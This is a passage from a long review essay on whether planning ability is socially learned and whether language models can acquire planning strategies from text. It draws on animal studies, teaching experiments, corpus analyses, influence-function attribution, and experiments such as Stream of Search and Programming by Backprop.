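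Apes and some members of the crow family prepare for events hours away. In experiments, a bonobo and an orangutan kept a tool overnight and used it to get food the next morning, and scrub jays stored food in a compartment where they had previously gone without breakfast. Psychologists disagree about whether the animals imagined the next morning or had learned something simpler. Either way, they acted on a future need, probably without copying others. There is no comparable evidence of animals adapting to circumstances as they prepare for the next year, so Schmied could still be right about career planning even if he is wrong about animals.

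People also use learned models of the world in tasks too new for any custom to cover. In the "two-step task", which Kuperwajs and colleagues call perhaps the most influential in the field, a person first picks A or B. Each usually leads to its own pair of further options, but occasionally leads to the other's pair. Suppose someone picks A, gets the pair that usually follows B, and wins money. A person who simply repeats rewarded actions will pick A again, while one who uses knowledge of what leads where will switch to B. People's choices show a mixture of both patterns. The task is not conclusive, because some researchers suspect that sophisticated habits could produce the same choices as planning, and it only requires looking two choices ahead.

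Schmied relies heavily on introspection. He watched his own mind during apparent planning and noticed only simple habits, but some planning may be too fast to notice. Kuperwajs and colleagues review brain recordings in which people seem to simulate a series of states with only 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. A slower process takes about 800 milliseconds a step and is probably closer to what planning feels like, so introspection might miss the faster one.

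Children's development fits both accounts. Five-year-olds can imagine events they are looking forward to, but they can't yet make plans that contain smaller plans or that branch depending on what happens midway. Children reach adult skill at planning in adolescence. By then their brains have matured, but they have also spent a decade among timetables, deadlines and adults asking them what they want to do when they grow up, so age alone cannot separate these causes. Comparing children of the same age with very different amounts of schooling would be more informative.

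One reader objected to Schmied's argument that someone locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at the game with nobody to copy. Schmied agreed, and said his core argument was that people can learn alone when feedback comes quickly, and that "anything else is intractable to learn". He therefore accepts that people can discover by themselves how to look ahead in a card game, and denies only that they can extend this to plans whose results arrive months later.

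Chess shows how the two kinds of learning might combine. Another commenter noted that a beginner hears from others that one should think several moves ahead, then learns by playing which ways of doing so work. Experience seems to change how people look ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues report good evidence that experts at four-in-a-row, a simpler board game, search more moves ahead than novices. If people can extend their planning this way in a game, Schmied needs to explain why they could not extend it a little further outside games, for example from an afternoon's errands to a week's.

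### Whether taught techniques carry over

Even if people learn many planning techniques from others, the techniques would matter much less if each worked only in the situation where someone learned it. Teaching experiments directly test whether techniques work in other situations, because the researchers know what they taught.

The most relevant studies are those of Callaway and colleagues, whose computer tutor taught people to plan backward in a game about a spider's web. The tutor corrected poor clicks and made people wait after each one. The table compares people who practised with the tutor to those who practised without feedback, on the same 0 to 100 scale as before. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

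| Test | With tutor | Without feedback | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Longer flight-planning game, same day | 74.6 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Longer flight-planning game, a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

The road trip was the only test that looked very different from the training. Participants played a travel agent who had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. They looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a slow search engine, and paid for every second. Prices varied widely in the airport cities and hardly at all elsewhere, so it made sense to check the destinations first, as it had in the web.

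An effect of 0.18 is small. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the tutored group would outscore one from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Nearly everyone in the tutored group had learned to plan backward in the web game, but they checked an airport hotel first on only 46.3% of road trips, against 39.4% for people who had practised without feedback. Everyone also had help making the connection, because questions before the road trip presented the web game as a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues accept that the result is probably an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory.

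Some of the benefit may also have come from habit more than understanding. In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy of planning backward in a setting where it was no longer especially effective, so they had not learned when to use it.

These results are fairly good by the standards of the field. Callaway and colleagues cite two reviews by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who looked for "far transfer", meaning benefits on tasks unlike the training. One review covered training in chess, music and working memory and found evidence against far transfer. The other concluded that cognitive training does not enhance general cognition. Such programmes try to improve thinking in general, whereas the tutor taught one procedure that also suited the later task. The reviews are therefore evidence against the idea that practice makes people better planners in general, but they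 are less relevant to whether a person can apply a specific technique in a new setting where it works.

In *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (1979), Alan Schoenfeld tested whether people can learn a technique from examples alone or need to have it named. Over two weeks, he gave seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley the same 20 practice problems and written solutions. Four of them also received a list of five strategies and notes on each solution showing where a strategy was used. The strategies were to draw a diagram, look for a pattern by trying small whole numbers, argue by contradiction, try a version of the problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals.

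One of the test problems was to prove that, for positive numbers p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16.

The algebra is messy with four variables, but the one-variable version only requires showing that (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2 for positive x, which is true because (x − 1)² is never negative. Multiplying four such inequalities together gives a lower bound of 2⁴ = 16. Three of the four students with the list solved the problem. Of the three without it, two got lost in the algebra, and one came close after noticing on her own that the practice solutions kept reducing the number of variables.

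The students with the list fully solved an average of 2.25 more problems out of five after the training than before, while the others showed no average gain. All four with the list improved more than any of the three without it, which would happen by chance one time in 35. The difference was clearest on the problem about patterns in small numbers, which everyone with the list solved and nobody else did. The students without the list had seen four problems solved in this way and could later quote some of them almost word for word, but they hadn't noticed the strategy.

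Seven students is a tiny sample, and the groups differed in other ways. The trained students practised one strategy per session and kept the list in front of them during the test, while the others saw the problems in mixed order. But a later replication with 28 student teachers also found an advantage for combining practice with explicit strategies. The test problems resembled the practice ones, so neither experiment provides much evidence about far transfer. Setting subgoals, the strategy on the list most useful for long-term planning, showed no clear benefit. Schoenfeld blamed the teaching and said that "subgoals" was a label for a whole class of skills.

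Students did not always use the strategies they knew. One trained student went straight into the algebra with the list of strategies beside her. She looked at it only when a recorded message told her, after five minutes, to stop and reconsider. She then chose the right strategy and solved the problem. Schoenfeld concluded that teachers have to explain when to use a strategy as well as how.

Schoenfeld's later work gave more weight to habits and attitudes. He compared a student who has only the tools of mathematics to someone who can use shop tools but is not a craftsman. Schoenfeld (2014) included monitoring one's own progress and one's "sense of self as a thinker" in a list of what matters in solving problems. The psychologist Lauren Resnick, quoted in SERC's *Competencies in Problem-Solving Domains*, had gone further in 1989 and suggested treating mathematics education as socialisation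 more than instruction. This is close to Schmied's idea that people use planning habits when they see themselves as the sort of person who would. On this view, the socially learned part of planning includes habits and attitudes as well as techniques, but that doesn't show that the ability to look ahead is also socially learned.

### A strong and a weak version of premise 1

Premise 1 has a strong version, in which culture supplies long-term planning itself, and a weak version, in which culture supplies techniques to a mind that can already plan. The evidence from rats, apes, jays and solitary card players favours the weak version wherever feedback comes within hours. For plans that take months or years, the strong version is still possible, but mainly because nobody has observed a person who grew up without other people's plans. Schmied also offers a milder form of his thesis that fits easily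 with the weak version. It holds that full long-term planning is too hard to compute, so people fall back on a learned sense of which actions are normal to try.

The two versions make different predictions about a system that learns only from text. If the strong version is right, text could be enough to teach the system long-term planning, provided that it contains the relevant behaviours. The system would learn to plan a project the way it learns to write a letter of complaint. Its ability would probably be uneven, good for the kinds of project that people write about and poor for others. Schmied infers that agentic behaviour is unlikely to emerge unless it is in the training data or training rewards it directly. A model might even absorb more than a person does, because pretraining pushes it to predict whatever comes next, so it can learn the name of the Congo's capital without having to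 care about the country.

If the weak version is right, text supplies planning techniques, but a model needs some ability to look ahead to make much use of them. It might develop that ability while learning to predict text, or later through reinforcement learning. Without it, the model would write plans with subgoals and deadlines in order, without detecting that the third step makes the fifth impossible. Of two models trained on the same books about planning, the one better at predicting consequences would benefit more. A model trained on no such books might still be able to plan, but clumsily.

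The teaching experiments suggest a further difficulty for a system that only reads. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues separated the tutor's corrections from its delays. People who received both scored 87.5, against 75.8 for people who practised without feedback. Those who received only corrections scored 71.8 and those who received only delays scored 77.7, neither reliably different from no feedback. Seeing what they should have done therefore did not measurably help people on its own. The experiment may understate the value of corrections, because without the delays each one stayed on the screen for only about a second. A model in pretraining gets constant feedback on whether it predicted the next word of somebody's plan, but not on whether the plan worked. Like the student who ignored her list for five minutes, it could also learn a strategy and leave it unused until something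 in the prompt triggered it.

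## What written text records of planning

What a model can learn about planning by predicting text depends on what people wrote down. A handbook on organising conferences might contain the advice to fix the date first and count back from it. This is description, text that states a strategy. A conference committee's emails might show the organisers discovering that the venue was full, arguing about alternatives and moving every deadline by two weeks. This is demonstration, text that shows someone carrying out a strategy, as debugging threads, worked solutions and lab notebooks also do. A narrative, such as a memoir about a conference that almost collapsed, includes motives and setbacks, but the author already knows the ending and tends to skip the dull parts, where much of the planning happens. The conference website is a finished product, which doesn't show the work behind it.

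### Why finished products dominate

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text into 24 formats. Product pages, news articles and content listings made up 28.4% of the corpus. Tutorials, documentation and question-and-answer forums, where one would expect many descriptions and demonstrations of planning, made up 5.0%. Personal blogs, which could contain almost anything, were the largest format at 22.9%. Most program code is also a finished product. Developers usually add code from other sources, and it typically accounts for another 10% to 30% of a corpus, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026).

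Even five per cent of 200 billion tokens is ten billion. *How2Everything* (2026) extracted 351,162 step-by-step procedures from 980,000 tutorial pages in a trial run alone. But many of these procedures are plans more than planning strategies. A recipe, for example, lists steps without explaining how to choose them. Text that explains how to choose steps is probably much scarcer, and Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that explicit checking and backtracking are rare even in mathematical web text.

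Most written text is a finished product because most readers want the result. Authors delete their false starts, and some of their thinking was never in words. Many different lines of thought could have produced the same page, and a model can often predict the page fairly well without working out which one produced it.

### Putting the missing reasoning back

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text X as the compressed result of unwritten thoughts Z. The probability of the text is then a sum over all the thoughts that might lie behind it:

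p(X) = Σ p(Z) p(X | Z).

Ordinary pretraining fits p(X), the distribution of the text itself, and never shows the model Z, the thoughts behind the text. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write plausible thoughts and insert them into mathematical web pages. One page described principal component analysis, a method for summarising data, which requires shifting the data so that its average is zero. The page gave little reason for this step beyond calling it necessary. The inserted passage explained that without it, the calculation would partly measure where the data's average lay instead of only how the data spread out.

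Ruan and colleagues then continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 5.7% after training on the original pages, 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of them, and 25.4% after training on pages with inserted thoughts. Much of the gain therefore came from spelling out the steps in any form. Some may also have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics, since it was a much stronger model. To reduce this concern, they had the small model write its own thoughts after a little initial help, then trained it on them. It improved over three rounds. The inserted thoughts are still guesses, and nobody checked them against what the pages' writers had been thinking.

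*Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finished software project as the "terminal state" of a process that included planning and debugging. Zeng and colleagues had a model invent a work history for each of about 300,000 public projects. In these histories, a main agent writes the requirements and decides which files to create and in what order, and sub-agents read existing files and write new ones. They then continued training Llama-3-8B on a mixture of text, 12% of which was either raw code or invented histories.

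The histories helped a little overall. The average score on a test of skills that agents need rose from 29.0 to 30.1. In another version, Zeng and colleagues refined the invented reasoning until it made the real code easier to predict, and that version scored 29.7. Results on the parts of the test that specifically covered planning were mixed:

| Planning subtask | Raw code | Invented histories | Refined histories |
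|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a reported fault | 37.0 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| Setting up a software environment | 19.0 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Research | 47.1 | 49.5 | 47.8 |
| Research, open-ended | 16.1 | 13.4 | 10.4 |

One possible reason is that the histories are too tidy. Zeng and colleagues replaced whatever a sub-agent wrote with the real code, so every file was right the first time. A model could learn from this how to put files in a sensible order, but little about what to do when a plan fails.

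### Tracing answers back to documents

These experiments add text and measure the effect. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead started from a model's answers and looked for the documents that had contributed to them. The obvious method is to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

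influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's prediction error on the document. The last term is the direction of parameter change that would make the model predict the document worse, and the minus sign reverses it. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the error on the whole corpus changes in each direction, and the first term measures how much the resulting change would raise f. A document scores highly if giving it more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

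Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked five million pretraining documents by how much they influenced its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about facts such as the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points and, for the larger model, simple equations.

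Factual and reasoning questions depended on different kinds of document. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The five million documents in the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but these documents had little influence, so missing answers do not fully explain the low figures.

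Text that showed the method did have influence. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions had their own set of influential documents. One influential document for the slope questions was JavaScript code that calculated a slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was an exam question about the same formula. For the larger model, documents like these were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions.

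This is good evidence that a model can take a procedure from text and apply it to new numbers. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a question about a slope determines which procedure to use, and choosing what to do is the hard part of planning. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining text. They accept that a few rare documents outside it could have mattered more, although they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

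### What later attribution studies add

Later work suggests caution with influence scores. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five tests in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice. They compared the changes that different examples would make to a model, since many attribution methods treat similar changes as a sign of influence. Different tests in similar formats gave clearly similar changes (about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is identical), while the same test in very different formats gave a similarity of about zero. High scores from such methods could therefore reflect a shared answer format rather than a shared skill.

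Kim and colleagues studied post-training examples and say that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. Ruis and colleagues also tested control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence among them, though they attribute some of the pattern to the way models set out their steps.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) deleted some of the training text and continued training without it. This was practical because their models had at most 152 million parameters. They trained the models on web text and arithmetic, including problems that required multiplying and then adding, and tested them on problems that required the reverse order. The largest model got 148 of 200 test problems right after they removed training text at random, and none after they removed the same amount of worked examples.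 Removing the same calculations written in prose or as code made little difference, with scores of about 144 and 139.

The experiment is better evidence about layout than about the difference between demonstrations and descriptions. The prose was also a demonstration ("Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34."), and only the worked examples had the same layout as the test. Lee and colleagues also found, using a somewhat different influence method, that rankings of individual passages did not carry over to another training run, but patterns for whole types of text did. This is some reason to trust conclusions about types of document, such as those of Ruis and colleagues, more than claims about any particular page.

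StackExchange, a technical question-and-answer site, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents for reasoning as its share of the corpus would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many as theirs would. But these sources were also over-represented among the documents that made correct answers less likely. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* found that adding pure code weakens mathematical reasoning when the total amount of training text is fixed. Code may teach procedures well but still not be a good substitute for text that explains them.

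### The missing record of long work

The texts in these studies are all short. Even the work histories that Zeng and colleagues invented averaged only about 12,000 tokens for a whole software project, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Records of work that lasted weeks, with the reasoning included, are much harder to find. Their scarcity is a serious objection to the idea that models learn long-term planning from text. Evolution may have given people an instinct for pursuing distant goals, but a model starts without one and would have to learn the equivalent from its training data.

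Yelin Kim (2026) argues in *The Conversations Beneath the Code* that public code captures "artifacts and not deliberation", because engineers do most of their deliberating in meetings, chat messages and whiteboard conversations. In her example, an engineer has to configure a program on a new group of machines, but some of the necessary facts are known only to the team that recently enlarged the system. An engineer who has just come from a meeting about the change will include those facts in the instructions to an AI agent, and the agent will succeed. Otherwise, the agent will rely on outdated documentation and fail. The code and the agent's log would record the failure but not the meeting that could have prevented it.

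The main reply is that long tasks consist of short patterns that are common in text. An organiser working on a three-week task repeatedly picks a subgoal, tries something, notices that it hasn't worked and changes the plan. Each step takes minutes, and people write about such steps constantly, in forum posts, complaints and detective stories. A model that learned a general version of each step would predict many documents better, so training ought to favour learning these general versions.

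Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether combining the patterns is a further skill. Yelin Kim thinks it is. She reads tests by the research organisation METR as showing that models did as well on subproblems taken from failed long tasks as on ordinary short problems, but became worse at keeping track of the state of the work. If she is right, models had learned the patterns from text but not the ability to keep them together for days.

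Some longer records do exist, at least for software. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that it connects a problem to its solution, with tests and reviewers' comments. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) linked up to five related pull requests into one long task. Training on 239 examples built from such chains improved agents more than training on much larger datasets did. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model already had most of the component skills but had not fully learned to combine them.

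Few other activities leave such a record, and people rarely publish one for a conference or a house move. Yelin Kim proposes to create such records by paying teams of four to six professionals to run fictional companies and recording everything they say and write during projects of one to three weeks. She has not yet shown that training on these recordings would help.

### Whom the model copies

In the sorting experiment by Thompson and colleagues, learners did best when they could choose teachers by their scores. A model in pretraining can't choose this way. It gets the same credit for predicting a muddled organiser's next sentence as for predicting a good one's, and it usually gets no information about whose conference went well. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, argues that models acquire skills because accurate prediction requires them. He suggests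 that this probably limits models to skills that the people who wrote the text had, though models might perform those skills better than people do.

To predict what both good and bad planners write, a model has to tell them apart, and the context often helps. For example, a forum thread may end with thanks and a report that the fix worked, while the title of a post-mortem shows that something went wrong. A model could learn from such clues which methods tend to succeed, even though its training never directly rewards it for using them.

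Developers also filter the corpus for quality, which changes whose writing the model learns from. Wettig and colleagues examined two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for educational value, multiplied the share of academic writing by 3.6 and of tutorials by 1.9, and cut the share of product pages by more than half. DCLM-fasttext more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums. Both filters favour formats that are more likely to explain or demonstrate something. But neither checks whether the advice works, so a clear, confident guide to a bad method could easily pass.

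*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which is about training software agents by imitation, warns that even a correct final fix does not show that the steps leading to it were worth copying. The agent may have spent an hour on unproductive steps before finding the fix by luck, and a model trained on that record also learns those steps.

### Reasoning written by earlier models

Developers also probably train almost all current models partly on text that other models wrote, according to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*. Some developers run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning from successful attempts and mix it into the pretraining text of later models. Others add reasoning to existing documents, much as Ruan and colleagues did. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), for example, uses a teacher model to insert thoughts throughout mid-training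 text. Models also influence which human writing is included, because DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

Model-written reasoning makes up for two weaknesses of human text. It spells out intermediate steps, and developers can select it by whether the answer was right. This selection works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly, which it can't do for a five-year plan.

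Model-written text in training data also makes it harder to tell where a strategy came from. If a recent base model plans well, it may have learned to do so from human authors, or from the output of an earlier model that discovered the strategy through reinforcement learning. In the second case the model still learned from text, but the text was not a record of human technique. To find out what human writing alone can teach, researchers would need to train a model on text from before about 2022, or on a corpus from which they had reliably removed the output of other models.

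## Whether copying text can teach a strategy that works in new situations

A model trained on thousands of conference emails can write another convincing one, but Premise 3 also requires it to have learned some of the thinking behind them. The model must be able to use that thinking in a situation the corpus doesn't cover, such as the venue flooding a week before the opening.

### Predicting a writer who wants something

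People usually write to achieve something, so what they write next depends on what they believe and want. An email that opens by listing everything wrong with the catering probably ends by asking for a refund. A model that infers the writer's goal will predict that ending better than one that knows only how emails usually end. Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models therefore come to represent the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, though roughly and only some of the time, and that these representations affect what the model writes.

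Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both, even where they conflict. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author type. Halfway through an article, the network's internal state indicated the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for one of the two consistent types, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

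Models that learned from real text show similar patterns. In one study, models read laboratory instructions and kept track of whether a beaker was full. When the researchers edited the models' internal representation of the beaker from full to empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour from it. This is a small step towards planning, because the models' representation of the world affected which action they wrote next.

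Modelling an agent is still different from being one. The encyclopedia network as a whole had no beliefs, since it contradicted itself from one article to the next, but it could act like a particular author when Andreas put it in the right state. Similarly, a model may predict quite well what a competent organiser would write, but it becomes something like an organiser only when a developer gives it a goal, carries out the actions it writes and shows it the results.

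Andreas doubted that the models of 2022 could plan well in this role. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each word, whereas standard planning methods search through branching possibilities for as long as they need. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, but the steps took up some of the few thousand tokens that a model could then read at once.

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle situations unlike those in its training text. A model could represent the goals of organisers whose venues are full and still be unable to work out what to do when a venue floods.

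### Copying someone who experiments

A sensible organiser whose venue had flooded would ring the university, two hotels and the insurer before deciding what to do. If a model could learn from text to gather information before deciding, it would not need to have read about floods to do the same. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) made a formal argument for this idea and tested it in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

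Suppose a learner sees recordings of an expert at work. In each recording, the expert faces n variables that affect one another in some unknown way, which changes from one recording to the next. The expert sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. The expert then receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and takes the best action:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x) to reach the goal.

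Here "do" means that someone set the variable rather than just observing its value. The experimenting part is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. Once the learner has carried it out on a new system, it has the same information about that system as the expert would have had, even if the training data never included such a system.

A case with three variables shows how this works. Suppose A, B and C all start at zero, and the learner can set any of them to 4 or −4. In every training recording, B had no effect on C, although the two sometimes rose and fell together because A affected both. In the new system, B does affect C. The learner runs through the routine and sees this:

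| Experiment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 4 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Set B to 4 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Set C to 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A raises B by half of A's value, and B lowers C by twice B's value. A's effect on C is the same as if it all passed through B. The best way to maximize C is to set B to −4, which makes C equal 8. Setting C to 4 directly, or setting A to −4, gives only 4. A learner that had learned the strategy would find the best action, but one that had learned the rule "B never matters to C" would miss it.

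This argument shows only that the learner would have enough information. A network trained by imitation might still copy the experiments without using the results, so Lampinen and colleagues tested what such networks do.

The experiment used five variables, A to E, with random noise and connections that changed from trial to trial. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing it learned about A automatically applied to D. Training had 1,277 possible patterns of connections, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the tests, the goal was to maximise E, and the strongest influence on E involved D.

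The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules could also have earned some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four such rules, including repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value of E and choosing the variable most strongly correlated with E. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched any of these rules.

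Networks that could only watch the system before acting did much worse, so the experiments were essential. Variety in training also mattered. Networks trained on 428 patterns of connections instead of 1,277 did worse on new patterns, and those trained on 195 did badly. A model that has seen a strategy in only a few kinds of situation may therefore fail to apply it in others.

Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five. The network did the same, even for sets of five that it had never seen an expert test, so it had learned how to choose its experiments rather than just repeat a fixed sequence.

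### The odd one out

The next task was closer to what an agent faces, because the network had to interpret pictures. It moved around a room containing objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the network earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. For three trials it had a magic wand that could, for instance, turn one object a unique colour. If picking up that object brought no reward, colour was not the rewarded feature. In the final trial there was no wand, and each object was unique in a different way.

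Networks learned the strategy from recordings of an expert and could apply it to new combinations of features. They learned much more readily when training also required them to predict explanations of what had happened, such as that the object was the only square one and that shape was the feature that mattered.

Explanations could even determine which feature a network used when the rewards were ambiguous. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

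Lampinen and colleagues then turned the task into text for Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features ever mattered, for example colour and shape. In the test game, the third feature mattered. Chinchilla chose which object to change and how, read the result, and made a final choice.

When the example games contained only moves and rewards, Chinchilla did not generalise to the third feature. It did generalise when the examples also included explanations of each result or step-by-step reasoning before the final choice, and it was most reliable when they included both. It also performed far better than chance when the final trial included an unexpected fourth object.

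The result depended on the examples in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues picked each prompt from ten candidates by testing them on the two familiar features. Chinchilla did noticeably worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as the answer was clear. The drop was largest when texture was the unfamiliar feature. The expert always tried texture last, so the examples where it stopped early never showed it trying texture or failing more than once.

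Chinchilla was trained only to predict text, so reinforcement learning cannot explain its behavior. However, the prompt spelled out the strategy in four worked examples. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can extend a strategy to a case its examples did not cover, but not that the model had learned this strategy from its corpus. Most evidence from prompting has this limitation. The smaller networks did learn the strategy in training, but from flawless recordings of one expert routine. A corpus is far messier, and real situations have more variables, some of which affect each other in loops.

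### Learning from a description

In Lampinen's experiments, someone always carried out the strategy, but much of the relevant text only describes what to do. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure that its training text only describes.

One experiment used short, generated computer programs that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic. The models saw the code and 30 worked examples for 100 of the programs, and only the code for another 100. Each test prompt contained the name of a program from the second group and an input, but not the code, and the model had to give the output.

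Training on code teaches a model to predict a program's text from its name, by minimising −log p(code | name). The test requires predicting the program's output from its name and an input, which depends on a different quantity, −log p(output | name, input). A model could therefore learn to recite a program perfectly without being able to run it.

Models that saw only the code scored close to zero. The successful method had two stages. Models first trained on the programs that came with examples, which taught them how code relates to behaviour, and then on the code alone for the other programs. After both stages, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave the right output 37% of the time. Reversing the order also worked to some extent. Models first read all the code and then practised on half of the programs, and reinforcement learning was more effective for this practice than imitation.

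After the first stage, reading a program's code helped models as much as seeing up to 100 worked examples of it. Both groups of models went through the first stage, so the comparison is fair, but that stage used 3,000 examples. Cook and colleagues also had to introduce each program's code with different wording. Even then, models followed the code more reliably when it was in the prompt.

Descriptions in prose worked less well than code, although the gap was smaller for larger models. This matters for planning because advice on planning is usually written in prose. Prose is often ambiguous. For example, "leave enough time for reviewing" doesn't specify how much time is enough.

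Descriptions did have one clear advantage, which was that they did not bias models towards common cases. Cook and colleagues invented three ciphers, which models had to learn from code, from examples, or from both. Like examples on the web, these were skewed towards a few popular settings, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Models that learned from the examples did worse on other settings, while those that learned from the code did not have this bias. Models that learned from both did best. Schoenfeld's students likewise did better when they were given the strategies in words as well as the worked solutions.

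Ordinary pretraining may provide something like the first stage, because textbooks and tutorials often explain a method and then work through examples. A model could learn from them how descriptions relate to behaviour, then apply this to methods it has only seen described. But Cook and colleagues found that training in stages worked better than mixing everything together, and most pretraining is closer to a mixture. Models probably learn some procedures from description alone, but less efficiently than in the experiment.

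Cook and colleagues cite work by Lukas Berglund and others that found the same effect with facts about behaviour. Models read about a fictional character's habits during training and later behaved accordingly, with no description in the prompt. Cook and colleagues also build on experiments by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others suggesting that a model may learn during training to give more weight to reliable sources. If this also holds for advice about planning, models could have a limited form of the selective copying that helped people pass on gnome sort.

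*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) offers a partial explanation of how strategies learned from text could transfer to new situations. It finds that coding models represent a program's function, language and strategy as separate components that can be recombined. Models that learned invented algorithms only in Python could use them in other programming languages. In a small artificial setting, predicting text was enough to produce reusable components, provided different parts of the data shared an underlying mechanism. Planning strategies would meet that condition if the same way of working backward occurs in texts about weddings, conferences and software releases.

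### Learning from a search that goes wrong

Most descriptions and many demonstrations leave out the mistakes. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether this matters, using a number game called Countdown. The player has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18:

74 + 24 = 98; 36 + 44 = 80; 98 − 80 = 18.

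The solution is short, but finding it can take a long search. A player starts with six possible pairs of numbers and four operations for each pair, which gives up to 24 first moves. There are then up to 12 second moves and 4 third moves, for a total of up to 1,152 sequences.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple search programs and ran them on 500,000 problems, recording each attempt, dead end and return to an earlier position in a plain written form. Only 57% of the searches succeeded. The researchers trained one model from scratch on these recordings, including the failures, and another on perfect solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on the searches got 51.27% right, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on perfect solutions.

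Part of the searching model's advantage is that it could try many combinations before it found the right one, while the other model had learned to commit to its first idea. But trying many combinations is also the main benefit of the strategy. The perfect solutions contained no examples of noticing a dead end and going back, so a model could not learn to do this from them. The work histories that Zeng and colleagues invented for software projects had the same gap, since every file in them was right the first time.

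The positions the searching model explored overlapped most with those of one of the 12 programs it learned from, but only moderately (0.57, where 1 is complete overlap), so it did not simply copy any one of them. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or by rewarding searches that were correct and short. Its score rose by about five or six percentage points, and it solved about 36% of a set of training problems left unsolved in the original recordings.

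That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a different one of the 12 programs might have solved many of those problems. In a stricter test, the model solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 could solve, so it had gone slightly beyond the programs it learned from.

Recordings of complete searches are also long. With five starting numbers, one recording could run to 60,000 tokens, far more than the model could read. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi and colleagues kept the recordings short by using search programs guided by rules of thumb, which solved fewer problems than complete searches. This trade-off would be much worse for a project that lasted weeks.

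The experiment used only one game, Countdown, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open how well searching transfers between subjects, or from formal problems to informal ones. Dead ends are obvious in Countdown because the numbers run out, but someone organising a conference may not discover until the week of the event that the venue they chose won't work.

### What watching cannot reveal

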